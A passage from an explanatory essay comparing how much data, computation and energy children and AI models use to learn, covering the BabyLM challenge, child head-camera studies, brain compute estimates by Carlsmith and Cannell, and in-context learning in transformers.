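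LeCun attributes the shortfall to the learning method. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he explained that he worked on video prediction for at least ten years before similar methods succeeded with text, and that video turned out to be much harder. A model can assign a probability to every possible next word, but nobody knows how to do this usefully for every possible next frame. V-JEPA 2 avoids the problem by predicting an abstract summary of the scene and ignoring details such as the movement of individual leaves. If LeCun is right that machines lack this kind of learning, the child's advantage in vision comes from a better way of learning, and the sceptical reply has moved the gap from language to vision without narrowing it.

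## Can a model learn from as much language and video as one child gets?

Several research groups have trained models on only a child's share of data, some with text and some with video from cameras that children wore. These experiments test how well a model learns from that amount, which comparing totals doesn't show. Text is the easier place to start because a child's words are simpler to count than the bits that reach its eyes.

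### How many words a child hears

Many estimates start from a 2017 study by Gilkerson and colleagues. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) uses it to estimate that a child hears 2 to 7 million words a year. This includes conversations that the child only overhears. The amount of speech addressed to the child can vary by a factor of ten or more between cultures and social groups. At 2 to 7 million words a year, a 12-year-old has heard 24 to 84 million words, which the paper rounds up to 100 million.

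Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, gave a wider range of estimates. A child surrounded by talk hears about a million words a month, or 60 million by age five. A child who hears little talk gets about 100,000 a month, or 6 million by five. Reading adds to the total later, and a 20-year-old who reads two or three books a week may have taken in 400 million words. Models at the time had trained on 500 billion to 3.6 trillion tokens. Frank estimated the gap at four or five orders of magnitude for children and at least three for the most literate adults.

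Developers have since used much more text, so the ratios have grown. The table shows the ratio of a model's training tokens to a person's words, both for a model of Frank's period and for the largest training set reported by a developer of open models, about 40 trillion tokens. Counting each token as a word overstates the model's word count by about a third.

| Person | Words | Ratio at 1 trillion tokens | Ratio at 40 trillion tokens |
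|---|---|---|---|
| Five-year-old who hears little talk | 6 million | 170,000 | 6.7 million |
| Five-year-old who hears a lot | 60 million | 17,000 | 670,000 |
| 12-year-old, Gilkerson's range | 24 to 84 million | 12,000 to 42,000 | 480,000 to 1.7 million |
| 18-year-old, Patel's estimate | 200 million | 5,000 | 200,000 |
| 20-year-old who reads two or three books a week | 400 million | 2,500 | 100,000 |

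Patel's figure of 200 million words by adulthood, about 11 million a year, is generous. With that figure, the ratio of training tokens to words reaches the "close to a million fold" he gives on the Dwarkesh Podcast only if the training set has 200 trillion tokens, towards the top of his range. A millionfold is a reasonable ratio for a young child but too high for an adult, unless the leading companies train on several times more text than open developers report.

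### The BabyLM challenge

These ratios all count the data a model was trained on, which may be more than it needed. BabyLM, an annual contest that began in 2023, tests how much language models need by limiting their training data. The main track allows at most 100 million words. A smaller track allows 10 million, roughly what a child hears in the first two to five years.

In the first round, the organisers supplied the text. About 56% of it was transcribed or scripted speech, mostly film subtitles, and the rest came from sources such as children's books and Wikipedia. Transcripts of adults talking to children made up only 5%, because fewer than 10 million words of them were available.

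The main test of grammar, BLiMP, has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. The sentences in a pair differ in one grammatical point, as in "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks". A model gets the pair right if it assigns a higher probability to the correct sentence, so guessing would score 50%. The scores below come from Warstadt and colleagues and from *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026).

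| Learner | Training text | BLiMP score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 design | 100 million words | 75% |
| ELC-BERT, 2023 winner | 10 million words | 80% |
| GPT-BERT, 2024 winner | 10 million words | 81% |
| ELC-BERT | 100 million words | 85% |
| GPT-BERT | 100 million words | 86% |
| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | 2 trillion tokens | 84% |
| Individual adults | | just under 90% |

The winners differ from ordinary language models in how they train. GPT-2, like most chatbots, learns to predict the next token from the text before it. BERT learns to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. GPT-BERT trains one network on both tasks. Bazin and colleagues found that models with some fill-in training do better on grammar tests, but they doubt that a model trained only to fill in words can model a person, who also has to produce sentences.

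ELC-BERT matched Llama 2 on BLiMP with about one 20,000th of the text. This is good evidence that a model can learn the grammar in BLiMP without trillions of words, and on this ability the data gap between model and child nearly disappears. But the result also shows that BLiMP measures only a narrow set of abilities. Llama 2, unlike ELC-BERT, can answer questions about history and write a passable letter. Its other two trillion tokens gave it those abilities without raising its BLiMP score.

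Several features of the contest also make the small models look better than they are:

- The organisers removed test items containing words that appeared fewer than twice in the 10-million-word training set.
- Models may read the same text repeatedly. The first two rounds set no limit, and entrants in the main track may now process up to a billion words in total, or ten passes over the corpus. A child hears each sentence once.
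- Entrants may choose their own text. Two thirds of GPT-BERT's came from outside the BabyLM corpus, half of that from Cosmopedia, a collection of textbooks and stories written by a larger language model. The larger model's training data doesn't count towards the 100 million words.
- On another set of tests, which covers tasks such as recognising paraphrases, the small models first train on labelled examples of the task. Without that extra training, the organisers' own models often scored no better than chance.

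### Harder grammar and knowledge of the world

Linguists who think children are born with some knowledge of grammar care most about constructions that children rarely hear. A favourite example is the yes-or-no question formed from a sentence like "The dog that is barking is hungry." A speaker moves the second "is" to the front to ask, "Is the dog that is barking hungry?" A learner who assumed that the first "is" moves would ask, "Is the dog that barking is hungry?"

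Bazin and colleagues reviewed experiments on such constructions and concluded that models trained on 100 million words or fewer don't consistently reach human level on any grammar test. A GPT-2 model trained on 10 million words scored 65% on a benchmark built from the linguists' examples. It barely beat chance on question formation, and increasing the text to 50 million words didn't help. According to studies the review cites, children's grammar is adult-like by about age five, after some 50 million words. That is close to Frank's upper limit, but at Gilkerson's rates a child that age would have heard only 10 to 35 million.

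The GPT-2 design is also the weakest in the table above, so a model like GPT-BERT might do better on questions. The results so far count against the claim that language models have already refuted the linguists, but they don't show that a model needs inborn grammar. The contest's organisers similarly report in Wilcox and colleagues (2025) that models can learn robust generalizations about language from a human-sized corpus, though not yet by mechanisms that resemble a child's.

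Another of the contest's tests measures whether a model follows grammatical rules or superficial ones. The model trains on labeled sentences that fit both kinds of rule, for example "label it 1 if it contains an adjective" and "label it 1 if it contains the word *the*". It is then tested on new sentences that fit only one of the two. Scores run from 1 for a model that always follows the grammatical rule to −1 for one that always follows the superficial one. ELC-BERT scored 0.47 and Llama 2 only 0.26, but most entries scored below 0.

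Progress since 2024 has been modest. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that 15 teams submitted 32 models in the 2025 round. The winner of the main track averaged 58.4 on the language tasks, below the 63.0 scored by GPT-BERT, which the organisers retrained under the new limit on repeated reading. In the smaller track, the winner beat GPT-BERT by one point. On a test of everyday knowledge, entries scored below 60%, where guessing would score 50%. Another paper at the workshop found that models trained on 100 million words were much worse than children at noticing when a speaker breaks the conventions of conversation.

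The 2026 round adds Dutch and Chinese in a new multilingual track. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026), an entry for Quebec French, lists the track's leading grammar scores as of 6 May: 80.75% for English, 81.70% for Dutch and 78.60% for Chinese. These are early figures, because the deadline for direct submissions was in July.

### Does more childlike data help?

Frank offered three explanations for children's efficiency: what evolution built in, what the senses add, and the social exchanges through which children learn language. Developers can give a model something like the last two, and BabyLM's entrants have tried, with little success so far.

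Language models don't seem to learn more from talk addressed to children than from an encyclopedia, though the evidence is mixed. Bazin and colleagues report that a GPT-2 model trained on 4.3 million words of such talk got the same BLiMP score as one trained on 4.3 million words of Wikipedia, but other experiments they reviewed found a benefit from childlike text. One of the contest's most popular ideas has been to imitate childhood by giving the model simple sentences before harder ones, but this hasn't consistently improved scores.

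*BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) explains why the organisers closed the separate tracks for learning from images and from a teacher model's feedback. No entry trained on images as well as text beat the organisers' baseline models, and no entry trained with feedback beat the best models trained on text alone. Both tracks also attracted few entries. The image track had just one in 2025, and the organisers acknowledge that the ready-made image encodings they supplied may have held models back. However, a 2025 workshop paper did beat the baselines by improving how a model combines words and pictures.

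Models did not clearly improve when given the kind of data children get, which suggests either that the data isn't the main reason for children's efficiency or that current models can't use it. Bazin and colleagues suggest, for instance, that a child may respond to whether the speaker is their caregiver, which a transcript doesn't convey. In either case, children and current models learn differently, and counting the input more fairly won't remove that difference.

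### One baby's video

A New York University team led by Wai Keen Vong and Brenden Lake tested whether a model could learn words from what a single child saw and heard, and published the results in *Science* in 2024. Scientific American's *A Camera-Wearing Baby Taught an AI to Learn Words* describes the experiment. A boy named Sam wore a head-mounted camera from time to time between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The team used 61 hours of the footage, roughly 1% of his waking life in that period.

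The model has one network that converts still frames from the video into lists of numbers and another that does the same for the transcribed speech. Training moves the lists for a frame and the words spoken at that moment closer together, and moves mismatched lists apart. If "ball" is often spoken when a ball is in view, the lists for the word and the image end up close together, even though no one labelled the ball.

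The team then tested whether the model could match a word to the right one of four images. It was right about 62% of the time, against 25% for guessing, and it also recognised many objects in photographs from outside Sam's recordings. Its accuracy was close to that of two models trained on far more data.

A generic learning method could therefore learn the meanings of some nouns from Sam's recordings, which surprised researchers who had expected a learner to need built-in assumptions about words. But the model learned only tens of words, while most two-year-olds understand about 300. It did well on "sand" and "car" and no better than chance on "hand" and "room", a pattern that Lake said doesn't match the words children learn first. Human transcribers had also divided the sound into words for the model, which a baby has to learn to do.

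The finding has held up in follow-up work. Sam was one of three children in a collection of about 400 hours of video, according to *EgoBabyVLM* (2026). Vong and Lake repeated the experiment in 2025 with all three children and several model designs, and *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input* (2026) describes the result as robust. The same paper reports an objection by Bowers, who argues that deep learning models train so differently from children that such results reveal nothing about how children learn. He may be right, but the objection matters less for the efficiency gap, because a machine that learned as much as a child from the same data would close the data gap even if it learned differently.

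The Vong model doesn't do that, and neither does a newer attempt. *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences* (2026) describes models trained on 2,441 hours of head-camera video from 48 children, 40 times the Vong model's footage. The words the models learned were related to one another in recognisably human ways, but the course of their learning as they got more experience differed substantially from children's. The paper concludes that linking words with what is in view is a workable way to learn early nouns, and that learning to see well enough from ordinary video is the harder problem.

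### How many years of seeing does a machine need?

Emin Orhan, who has trained models on similar video, estimated how much visual experience models would need to match human accuracy on ImageNet, a test of sorting photographs into a thousand categories. In *How much human-like visual experience do current self-supervised learning algorithms need* (2022), he trained vision models without labels on increasing amounts of natural video and extrapolated the trend. He estimated that they would need a million to a billion years of visual experience, depending on the algorithm, and even more for tests with distorted or unusual images. Orhan warned that the exact numbers depended on his assumptions, but even the most optimistic estimates were orders of magnitude longer than a human life.

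A year later Orhan drastically revised the estimate. The first study had increased only the amount of data. In *Scaling may be all you need for achieving human-level object recognition capacity with human-like visual experience* (2023), he also increased model size and image resolution, using up to 5,000 hours of video and models of up to 633 million parameters. He estimated that a model with 2.5 billion parameters would reach roughly human accuracy after 20,000 hours of high-resolution video. That is 2.3 years of continuous footage, or about five years of a young child's waking time.

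The shortest estimate therefore fell by a factor of more than 400,000 in a year, although human learning hadn't changed. The earlier figure should no longer serve as evidence of a huge gap in vision. The later figure gives more support to sceptics about the gap, but it is also a projection, from a quarter of the required video and a model a quarter of the required size. A model that learns without labels also needs some labelled photographs before it can name the categories. And ImageNet tests whether a model recognises objects, not whether it understands what happens when someone pushes them.

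### Newborn chicks

Any comparison between models and people has to settle what experience to count. This is much easier with newly hatched chicks, because an experimenter can control everything they see from hatching. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023), in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, used this control to compare chicks with vision transformers, image models built on the same type of network as most language models.

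The researchers raised chicks in chambers that contained a single object and tested whether the birds recognised it from new angles. They then built a copy of the chamber in a video game engine and recorded what a simulated animal would see as it moved around inside. The models trained on these images without labels, relying on the fact that views close together in time usually show the same thing. The models solved the same recognition task as the chicks, and the researchers concluded that they needed no more data than newborn brains.

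This experiment is the cleanest evidence that the data gap can be close to zero for a particular ability, and strong evidence that a generic network doesn't always need vastly more examples than an animal. But recognising one object from a new angle is among the simplest things a visual system does, and the experiment didn't measure how quickly either learner would then learn something else. The models could also go over the recorded images many times, which matters when comparing computation.

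### Abilities that child-sized experiments leave out

The most important omission is learning a new task from an explanation. Frank points out that even a child who has heard very little language can learn the rules of a new board game at school. The BabyLM organisers considered testing their models with instructions and examples in a prompt, but gave up because in-context learning doesn't emerge reliably from so little text. Charpentier and colleagues cite research that found the internal mechanisms for in-context learning only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, which is 25 to 50 times the main track's budget. That gap is much smaller than a millionfold, but a model in which these mechanisms have just appeared is still far from learning a board game.

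These experiments also give the model a narrower task than the child's. The models entered in BabyLM process text, so they never have to find words in a stream of sound or pronounce them. The video models match nouns to objects, but children soon learn verbs, sentence structure and abstract ideas from their own experience as well, according to Eva Portelance, a computational linguist quoted by Scientific American. Neither kind of model can point at something and ask its name, or push a cup off a table to see what happens.

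Part of the apparent gap may come from the tests. Frank notes that researchers usually give children simple tasks with a lot of help and give language models hard ones with none, and that few experiments with children use language alone. Fairer tests would probably make the models look somewhat better. He still expects a gap, because adults pass most of the tests that researchers set for large models after hearing and reading far fewer words than the models do.

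The video experiments, by contrast, give the model too little data. The 2,441 hours of video from 48 children average 51 hours per child, less than five days of waking life. If a model trained on this video does worse than a three-year-old, the missing 99% of each child's experience may be part of the reason.

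## How much computation does a human lifetime use, compared with training a model?

Counts of words and hours of video don't measure how much processing a learner does on each one. Outsiders can estimate the processing in a training run from the number of chips and how long they ran, but nobody can do this for a brain, so researchers estimate how many FLOP/s a computer would need to do what a brain does and multiply by the number of seconds a person spends growing up. Plausible values for the FLOP/s figure differ by a factor of 10,000, which causes most of the disagreement about the compute gap.

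### Estimating the brain's FLOP/s

Most writers start from Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* Drawing on conversations with more than 30 experts, Carlsmith estimated how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer to do any cognitive task a brain can do, given the right software. He was not trying to find the brain's "true" FLOP/s.

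Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, compares estimating the brain's computation to counting the bricks in an old bridge. A builder can learn from the count how many bricks are enough, but far fewer may also work.

He gives most weight to a method that counts signals between nerve cells:

1. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses.
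2. A neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times a second on average, so 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses every second.
3. Modelling the effect of one signal on the receiving neuron takes 1 to 100 FLOP, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.
4. Modelling each neuron's "decision" whether to fire takes another 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron. Across all neurons, that is again 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

Carlsmith assumes that the brain's other signalling, such as chemicals that diffuse between cells, adds little because it is slower, rarer or less precise. He also expects learning to fit within the same range, but calls it a significant source of uncertainty, and learning matters most for a comparison with training.

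His other methods give a much wider spread:

| Method | Whole-brain estimate (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|
| Signals between cells | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| Scaling up a simple model of the retina | 10¹² to 10¹⁵ |
| Scaling up neural networks that imitate the retina | 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ |
| Scaling up image-recognition networks | 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Comparing the brain's communication with one chip's | 10¹⁴ or less |
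| Comparing its communication with supercomputers' | 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |

The two retina rows rest on different assumptions about what the retina does. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, assumed that it detects edges and motion, which takes about 10⁹ calculations a second. The retina also does other things, such as anticipating where a moving object will go. Neural networks trained to predict the output of its cells need 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, though the same job may require far less. Estimating the whole brain's computation from either figure means multiplying it by between a thousand and a million, depending on whether one scales by weight, cell count or energy use.

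The image-recognition row depends on guesses about how much of the visual cortex works on recognising objects, and Carlsmith calls his inputs "very made-up". The communication rows come from work he did not check. Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Paul Christiano* records the view of Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, that the brain moves information around no better than a V100, an Nvidia chip that performs up to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. The research group AI Impacts started from a similar idea but compared the brain with supercomputers, and its result is at least a hundred times higher.

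Better data would narrow these ranges, but neuroscientists cannot yet record all of a neuron's inputs in a living brain. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, but Carlsmith notes that nobody has built a simulation that behaves like the real worm across a wide range of situations. Some experts therefore trust simple models until someone shows that the extra detail matters, while others treat every biological detail as necessary until someone shows that it isn't.

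Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the human brain, and puts the chance that more than 10²¹ is needed at under 10%. He warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may lean towards low figures.

### Why some estimates are lower and others higher

The main argument for a lower figure is that simulating the brain's machinery takes far more computation than doing the brain's work. A computer simulating a pocket calculator transistor by transistor would perform an enormous number of operations for each sum, which it could do directly in one. Simulating neurons may be similarly wasteful, because they are noisy, many of them carry much the same signal, and evolution could not redesign them from scratch. Byrnes takes this view, and his guess that one gaming graphics card might be enough implies about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Carlsmith finds the arguments for figures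 below his range more convincing than those for figures above it.

On the other side is a 2021 paper by David Beniaguev and colleagues, who trained a neural network to reproduce the firing of a detailed simulation of a single cortical neuron, millisecond by millisecond. A good match required five to eight layers, whereas the usual simple model treats a neuron as a single unit. Carlsmith, working from an early version of the paper, estimates that modeling every neuron this way could take about 10²¹ FLOP/s for the whole brain, or 10¹⁰ per neuron.

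The experiment is good evidence that a neuron is complicated, but weaker evidence about how much computation the brain's abilities require, because nobody has shown that thinking depends on reproducing each cell's firing so exactly. Other ways of imitating the cell may also take less computation than this network.

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and computer hardware, gets 10¹⁶ a different way. He starts with about 10¹⁴ signals across synapses a second, as Carlsmith does, and multiplies by 100 because he counts one operation in the brain as worth about a hundred on a chip. His reason is that a synapse does work only when a signal arrives, while a chip usually performs the calculation for every connection at every step, even where the input is zero.

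### From one second to a lifetime

Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague at Open Philanthropy, used his estimates in a 2020 report forecasting when developers could afford to train an AI system able to transform the economy. One of her reference points, the lifetime anchor, is the computation a brain performs from birth to maturity, which Epoch AI puts at age 32. Thirty-two years is about a billion seconds, so a brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s performs about 10²⁴ FLOP in that time. People often cite the anchor as 10²⁷ FLOP because Cotra assumed that engineers' first attempts would be about a thousand times less efficient than nature. She gave the anchor only 5% of the weight in her forecast and relied mostly on how existing neural networks behave.

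Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4, released in 2023. The table shows that total, and Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶, divided by a human lifetime's computation at each estimate of the brain's speed.

| Brain FLOP/s | Where the figure comes from | FLOP by age 32 | GPT-4 ÷ person | Grok 4 ÷ person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | Bottom of Carlsmith's range | 10²² | 2,000 | 50,000 |
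| 10¹⁴ | One gaming card (Byrnes) | 10²³ | 200 | 5,000 |
| 10¹⁵ | Carlsmith's central figure | 10²⁴ | 20 | 500 |
| 10¹⁶ | Cannell | 10²⁵ | 2 | 50 |
| 10¹⁷ | Top of Carlsmith's range | 10²⁶ | 0.2 | 5 |
| 10²¹ | Every neuron a deep network | 10³⁰ | 0.00002 | 0.0005 |

The central estimate is that training Grok 4 took 500 times as much computation as a human lifetime. The ratio given earlier was roughly 900 because it counted a lifetime up to age 18, while this one counts up to age 32. The choice of age makes little difference compared with the uncertainty in the ratio, which ranges from 5 to 50,000. If the estimate based on complex neurons is right, people use far more computation to learn than models do.

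Carlsmith's figures estimate how much computation would be enough to match the brain, but less may be needed. A lifetime total based on them probably overstates what a human-level learner needs, so the true compute gap may well be larger than a factor of 500. The models' totals can also overstate the need, because they measure the compute developers used, and a later model may reach the same level with less.

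Even if the compute gap is 500-fold, it is much smaller than the data gap, which is 50,000- to 500,000-fold in words, so a brain must do more computation per word. By the age of 18, a brain has performed about 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP for each of the 200 million words in Patel's count. If Grok 4 trained on 10 to 100 trillion tokens, it used 5 × 10¹² to 5 × 10¹³ FLOP per token, which is 60 to 600 times less. These figures are loose because much of the brain's computation goes into seeing and moving, and part of Grok 4's went into reinforcement learning. Still, they suggest that some of people's sample efficiency may come from doing more computation on each example.

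Whether to count one brain or many depends on the ability. Almost everyone learns to talk, so one lifetime is a fair measure of the computation needed to learn to talk. Very few people could become Go champions, and the tens of thousands of children who enter full-time Go schools produce only a handful of top players. If finding one champion takes 10,000 young brains, the human total is 10²⁸ FLOP, or 20 times the computation used to train Grok 4. The other 9,999 children also learned to read and cook, however, so not all of that computation should count toward Go. Still, comparing a champion's single lifetime with a Go program's training run understates the human total, because it leaves out the children who did not become champions.

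### Do brains and networks lie on one curve?

Cannell argued in 2022 that this whole debate about efficiency starts in the wrong place. On his account, the ability of a well-designed brain or network is roughly proportional to the total computation it has used for learning. People are clever because they have large brains and long childhoods, and the brain has no special trick that engineers still need to discover. If he is right, the compute gap is close to one. He estimated training computation for eight animal brains or parts of brains and nine neural networks, and ranked them by ability. Some of his figures are:

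| Learner | Total FLOP | Ability |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 10¹¹ | Basic movement |
| Honey bee | 10¹⁷ | Navigation, foraging |
| AlexNet (2012) | 5 × 10¹⁷ | Sorting photographs |
| AlphaGo (2016) | 5 × 10²⁰ | Professional-level Go |
| Cat | 2 × 10²¹ | Hunting, play |
| Raven | 2 × 10²² | Tool use, planning |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3 × 10²³ | Many language tasks |
| Human language areas | 10²⁴ | Language |
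| Whole human brain | 10²⁵ | General intelligence |

Larger totals do go with more general ability, and a worm, a bee, a cat and a person come out in the right order. But the table covers 14 orders of magnitude, so an error of a factor of 100 in any row would barely change the ranking, and the dispute over the compute gap concerns a factor of that size. Cannell also ranks intelligence by judgement, without a scale, so the ranking cannot show that ability rises in proportion to computation.

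How well people fit the curve also depends on Cannell's factor of 100 for converting the brain's operations into a chip's. Without it, 2 × 10¹⁴ synapses working about once a second for a billion seconds come to 2 × 10²³ FLOP. That is slightly below GPT-3's total, although GPT-3 was well short of an educated adult at most things. Cannell's reason for the factor is sensible for estimating what it would take to run a brain on today's chips. It is much weaker as evidence that brains and networks learn equally efficiently, because people disagree about how large the factor should be.

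Cannell's curve can also be tested against later models. Training GPT-4 took about twice the computation he estimated for a human brain, and training Grok 4 took about 50 times his estimate. Read strictly, the curve implies that both should have matched people in every ability. Both had a wider range of knowledge than most people, but Grok 4 could not learn a new job over a few months as an ordinary graduate can. However, Cannell expected systems to match people between 2026 and 2032, said his brain figures could be off by about a factor of ten, and allowed that progress might need new algorithms. Those allowances are reasonable, but they make the curve too imprecise to distinguish a 50-fold efficiency gap from no gap.

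Cannell explains the exceptions partly by differences in what each learner experiences. The long-finned pilot whale has about twice as many neurons in its cortex as a person. He attributes the whale's lesser achievements to a faster childhood and to the open ocean, which offers little to learn from and few uses for tools. If he is right, computation alone does not determine ability, and the formula must also include the quality of the data.

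### Energy

Training Grok 4 took roughly 100,000 times as much energy as a 20-watt brain uses in 18 years. That ratio is how much more computation the model used, multiplied by how much more energy its hardware used per operation.

If the brain runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, it performs about 5 × 10¹³ FLOP per joule. The Grok 4 run managed about 4.5 × 10¹¹, so hardware accounts for a factor of about 110 in the energy gap, and extra computation accounts for the remaining factor of 900. The size of the gap is fairly certain because it doesn't depend on an estimate of the brain's FLOP/s, but the split does. At 10¹³ FLOP/s, chips and brains would be about equally efficient, and nearly the whole gap would come from the way models learn. At 10¹⁷, hardware would account for a factor of 11,000 and extra computation for only 9.

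The electricity would still be cheap. At the efficiency of the Grok 4 run, a machine performing 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would draw about 2.2 kilowatts, roughly as much as an electric kettle, and would cost 33 cents an hour to power at 15 cents a kilowatt-hour. If a program could do a person's job on that much computation, the hardware's energy inefficiency would not stop a company from running it.

Sam Altman made his remark about the energy it takes to raise a person on 20 February 2026, at an event held by an Indian newspaper. The Indian Express' *‘Humans use lot of energy too’* (2026) reports that the interviewer asked whether one ChatGPT query uses as much energy as 1.5 iPhone charges, and Altman replied that it was nowhere near that. The available figures support him on this point, since 1.5 charges use around 20 watt-hours and Epoch AI estimated 0.3 watt-hours for a typical query. He also accepted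 that the industry's total energy consumption is a fair concern.

Critics on social media responded with their own calculations. One calculated that a person eats about 17 megawatt-hours of food in 20 years, while training GPT-4 took 50 gigawatt-hours, enough to raise 3,000 people. The food figure is correct for a diet of 2,000 kilocalories a day, but the critic gave no source for the GPT-4 figure.

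Dividing both totals by the work done is more informative, since millions of people may share one model. Suppose someone works 2,000 hours a year for 40 years. Spread over that time, twenty years of food adds about 3.5 watt-hours to each working minute, and running the body at about 100 watts adds 1.6. A question that takes a person a minute to answer therefore uses about 5 watt-hours. A model that uses 310 gigawatt-hours in training and 0.3 watt-hours per answer averages less than that, including training, after about 65 billion answers, or just over two months at a billion a day.

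This sum combines the energy used to run GPT-4o with the energy used to train Grok 4, and a task that takes a model hours would need far more than 0.3 watt-hours. Several of Altman's critics also raised a more basic objection. People eat whether or not anyone asks them questions, so giving a question to a model does not save the food.

### How close is the brain to physical limits?

How far the hardware factor can fall depends on how close the brain is to the physical limit on efficiency. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. Carlsmith calculates that the brain's 20 watts could power at most about 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second. An ordinary FLOP erases several bits, so an ideal machine running on 20 watts could do about 10²¹ low-precision FLOP/s, or about 10¹⁹ with the kind of multiplying circuit that chips use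 now. Those limits are 10,000 to a million times Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain, which seems to leave a lot of room for better hardware.

Cannell thinks Landauer's minimum is the wrong standard for comparison. A working device has to switch reliably, which he estimates takes about 10⁻¹⁸ joules, over 300 times the minimum. It also has to move signals, which he argues takes most of the energy. From these energy requirements, he concludes that a 10-watt computer could not do much more than a brain does. He adds that chips are approaching the same limits, so their rapid improvement should end at about the point where they match the brain.

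Wiring plausibly dominates the brain's energy budget, but that doesn't show that the brain has the best possible layout. Evolution had to build a computer that grows from a single cell, fits inside a skull and works with slow, unreliable parts. Carlsmith treats those constraints as a reason to think that something more efficient is possible. He doesn't consider Landauer's principle a strict limit either, because in theory a machine can do long computations while erasing very few bits.

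If Cannell is right, chips may close most of the 110-fold hardware gap and improve little after that. This limit would not apply to the factor of 900, which a better learning algorithm could reduce on existing chips.

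## Does learning from the prompt match human learning?

The comparisons so far have mostly been between a person's upbringing and a model's training. Some sceptics about the data gap argue that a person learning something new should instead be compared with a trained model doing in-context learning, which means working from the text in its prompt.

### How a transformer learns from its prompt

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of network that turns each token into a list of numbers and revises the lists layer by layer. In each layer, an operation known as attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones:

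1. The layer computes three new lists from each token's list: a query, a key and a value.
2. It compares the query of token i with the key of every token j up to that point, by multiplying them entry by entry and adding the products. The result is a match score, sᵢⱼ.
3. It turns the scores into weights that add up to one: wᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ). A token whose score is higher by 1 gets 2.7 times the weight.
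4. It multiplies each token's value by its weight and adds the total to token i's list.

The parameters that produce the queries, keys and values stay the same after training, but the attention weights depend on the prompt, so the network can process each prompt differently.

*An all-transistor physical-learning transformer can be trained to perform in-context learning* (2026), a paper on electronic circuits that work as a transformer, contrasts learning from the prompt with memory. A model that names the first man on the Moon must have stored the answer in its parameters. But if the prompt says that Anna and Grzegorz walked up a hill and only Anna came down, the model can identify who is still there by copying a name from the prompt, even one that wasn't in its training data.

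Two layers are enough for a basic version of this copying. Suppose the prompt is "c 4, h 7, m 2, h" and the model must give the number paired with h. In the first layer, each number attends to the token just before it, so the list for 7 also records the h. In the second layer, the query from the final h matches the key of that list, and attention copies the 7 into the answer. The same parameters work for pairings that never occurred in training.

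Large models have many more layers and do much more than copy. One hypothesis is that their early layers collect information about the whole prompt and their later layers adapt their calculations to it. According to *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026), nobody yet knows how the parts of the network interact to do this.

Nobody programs in-context learning into a model. After each prediction during training, the model reads the correct token and can use it to improve the next prediction. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025) explains that this is the usual set-up for teaching a network how to learn, so it is unsurprising that training on internet text produces in-context learning. In 2001, researchers trained an older kind of network to learn from examples in its input.

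Learning from the prompt still depends on suitable training data. *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* reviews experiments showing that this ability can emerge when the data has many categories and a lot of variation within each, and that it can fade if training goes on long enough. In *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (2026), a model that had only been pretrained could recall a fact about someone when the grammar of the prompt made clear which kind of fact to give, but it couldn't work out the kind of fact from examples. Fine-tuning, which means training a pretrained model further on a smaller set of examples, fixed this, and the improvement carried over to people not in those examples.

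### The case for comparing a prompt with a lesson

Someone who learns a board game in ten minutes already knows what turns, rules and winning are. Pretraining gives a model equivalent background, so a fair comparison would count only the examples in the prompt and the examples in the lesson, leaving out both the model's pretraining and the person's earlier experience.

A commenter in the Hacker News thread *The sample efficiency black hole* (2026) disputed Patel's essay, arguing that in-context learning can work from a few samples or even one. The commenter called the mechanism crude but said it does teach models new programming languages. Patel had used the same example to argue that a pretrained model needs a hundred professors to learn a new language. The two are probably thinking of different levels of skill. A manual in the prompt may be enough for a model to write working code in an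 unfamiliar language, but AI developers still buy large amounts of expert data to make models reliable at each kind of job.

Whether in-context learning counts as learning is also debatable, since the model doesn't store what it observes. De Wynter (2026) argues in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* that it meets a mathematical definition of learning, but that the models rely on prior knowledge as well as the examples. People also rely on prior knowledge when they learn quickly, so this is hardly an objection to the comparison.

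### Learning a language from one book

Garrett Tanzer and colleagues devised a direct test in 2023. Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea, has fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web, but a linguist has written a grammar of it. In the test, a model receives material from the grammar, a word list and 375 sentences paired with their translations, and then has to translate. The score, chrF, runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many short sequences of letters the translation shares with a reference translation.

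The team also had a person learn Kalamang from the same materials. The table shows scores for translating from English into Kalamang. The Gemini result comes from *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (2025), and the results for Alibaba's Qwen-Long model come from *MiniMax-01* (2025).

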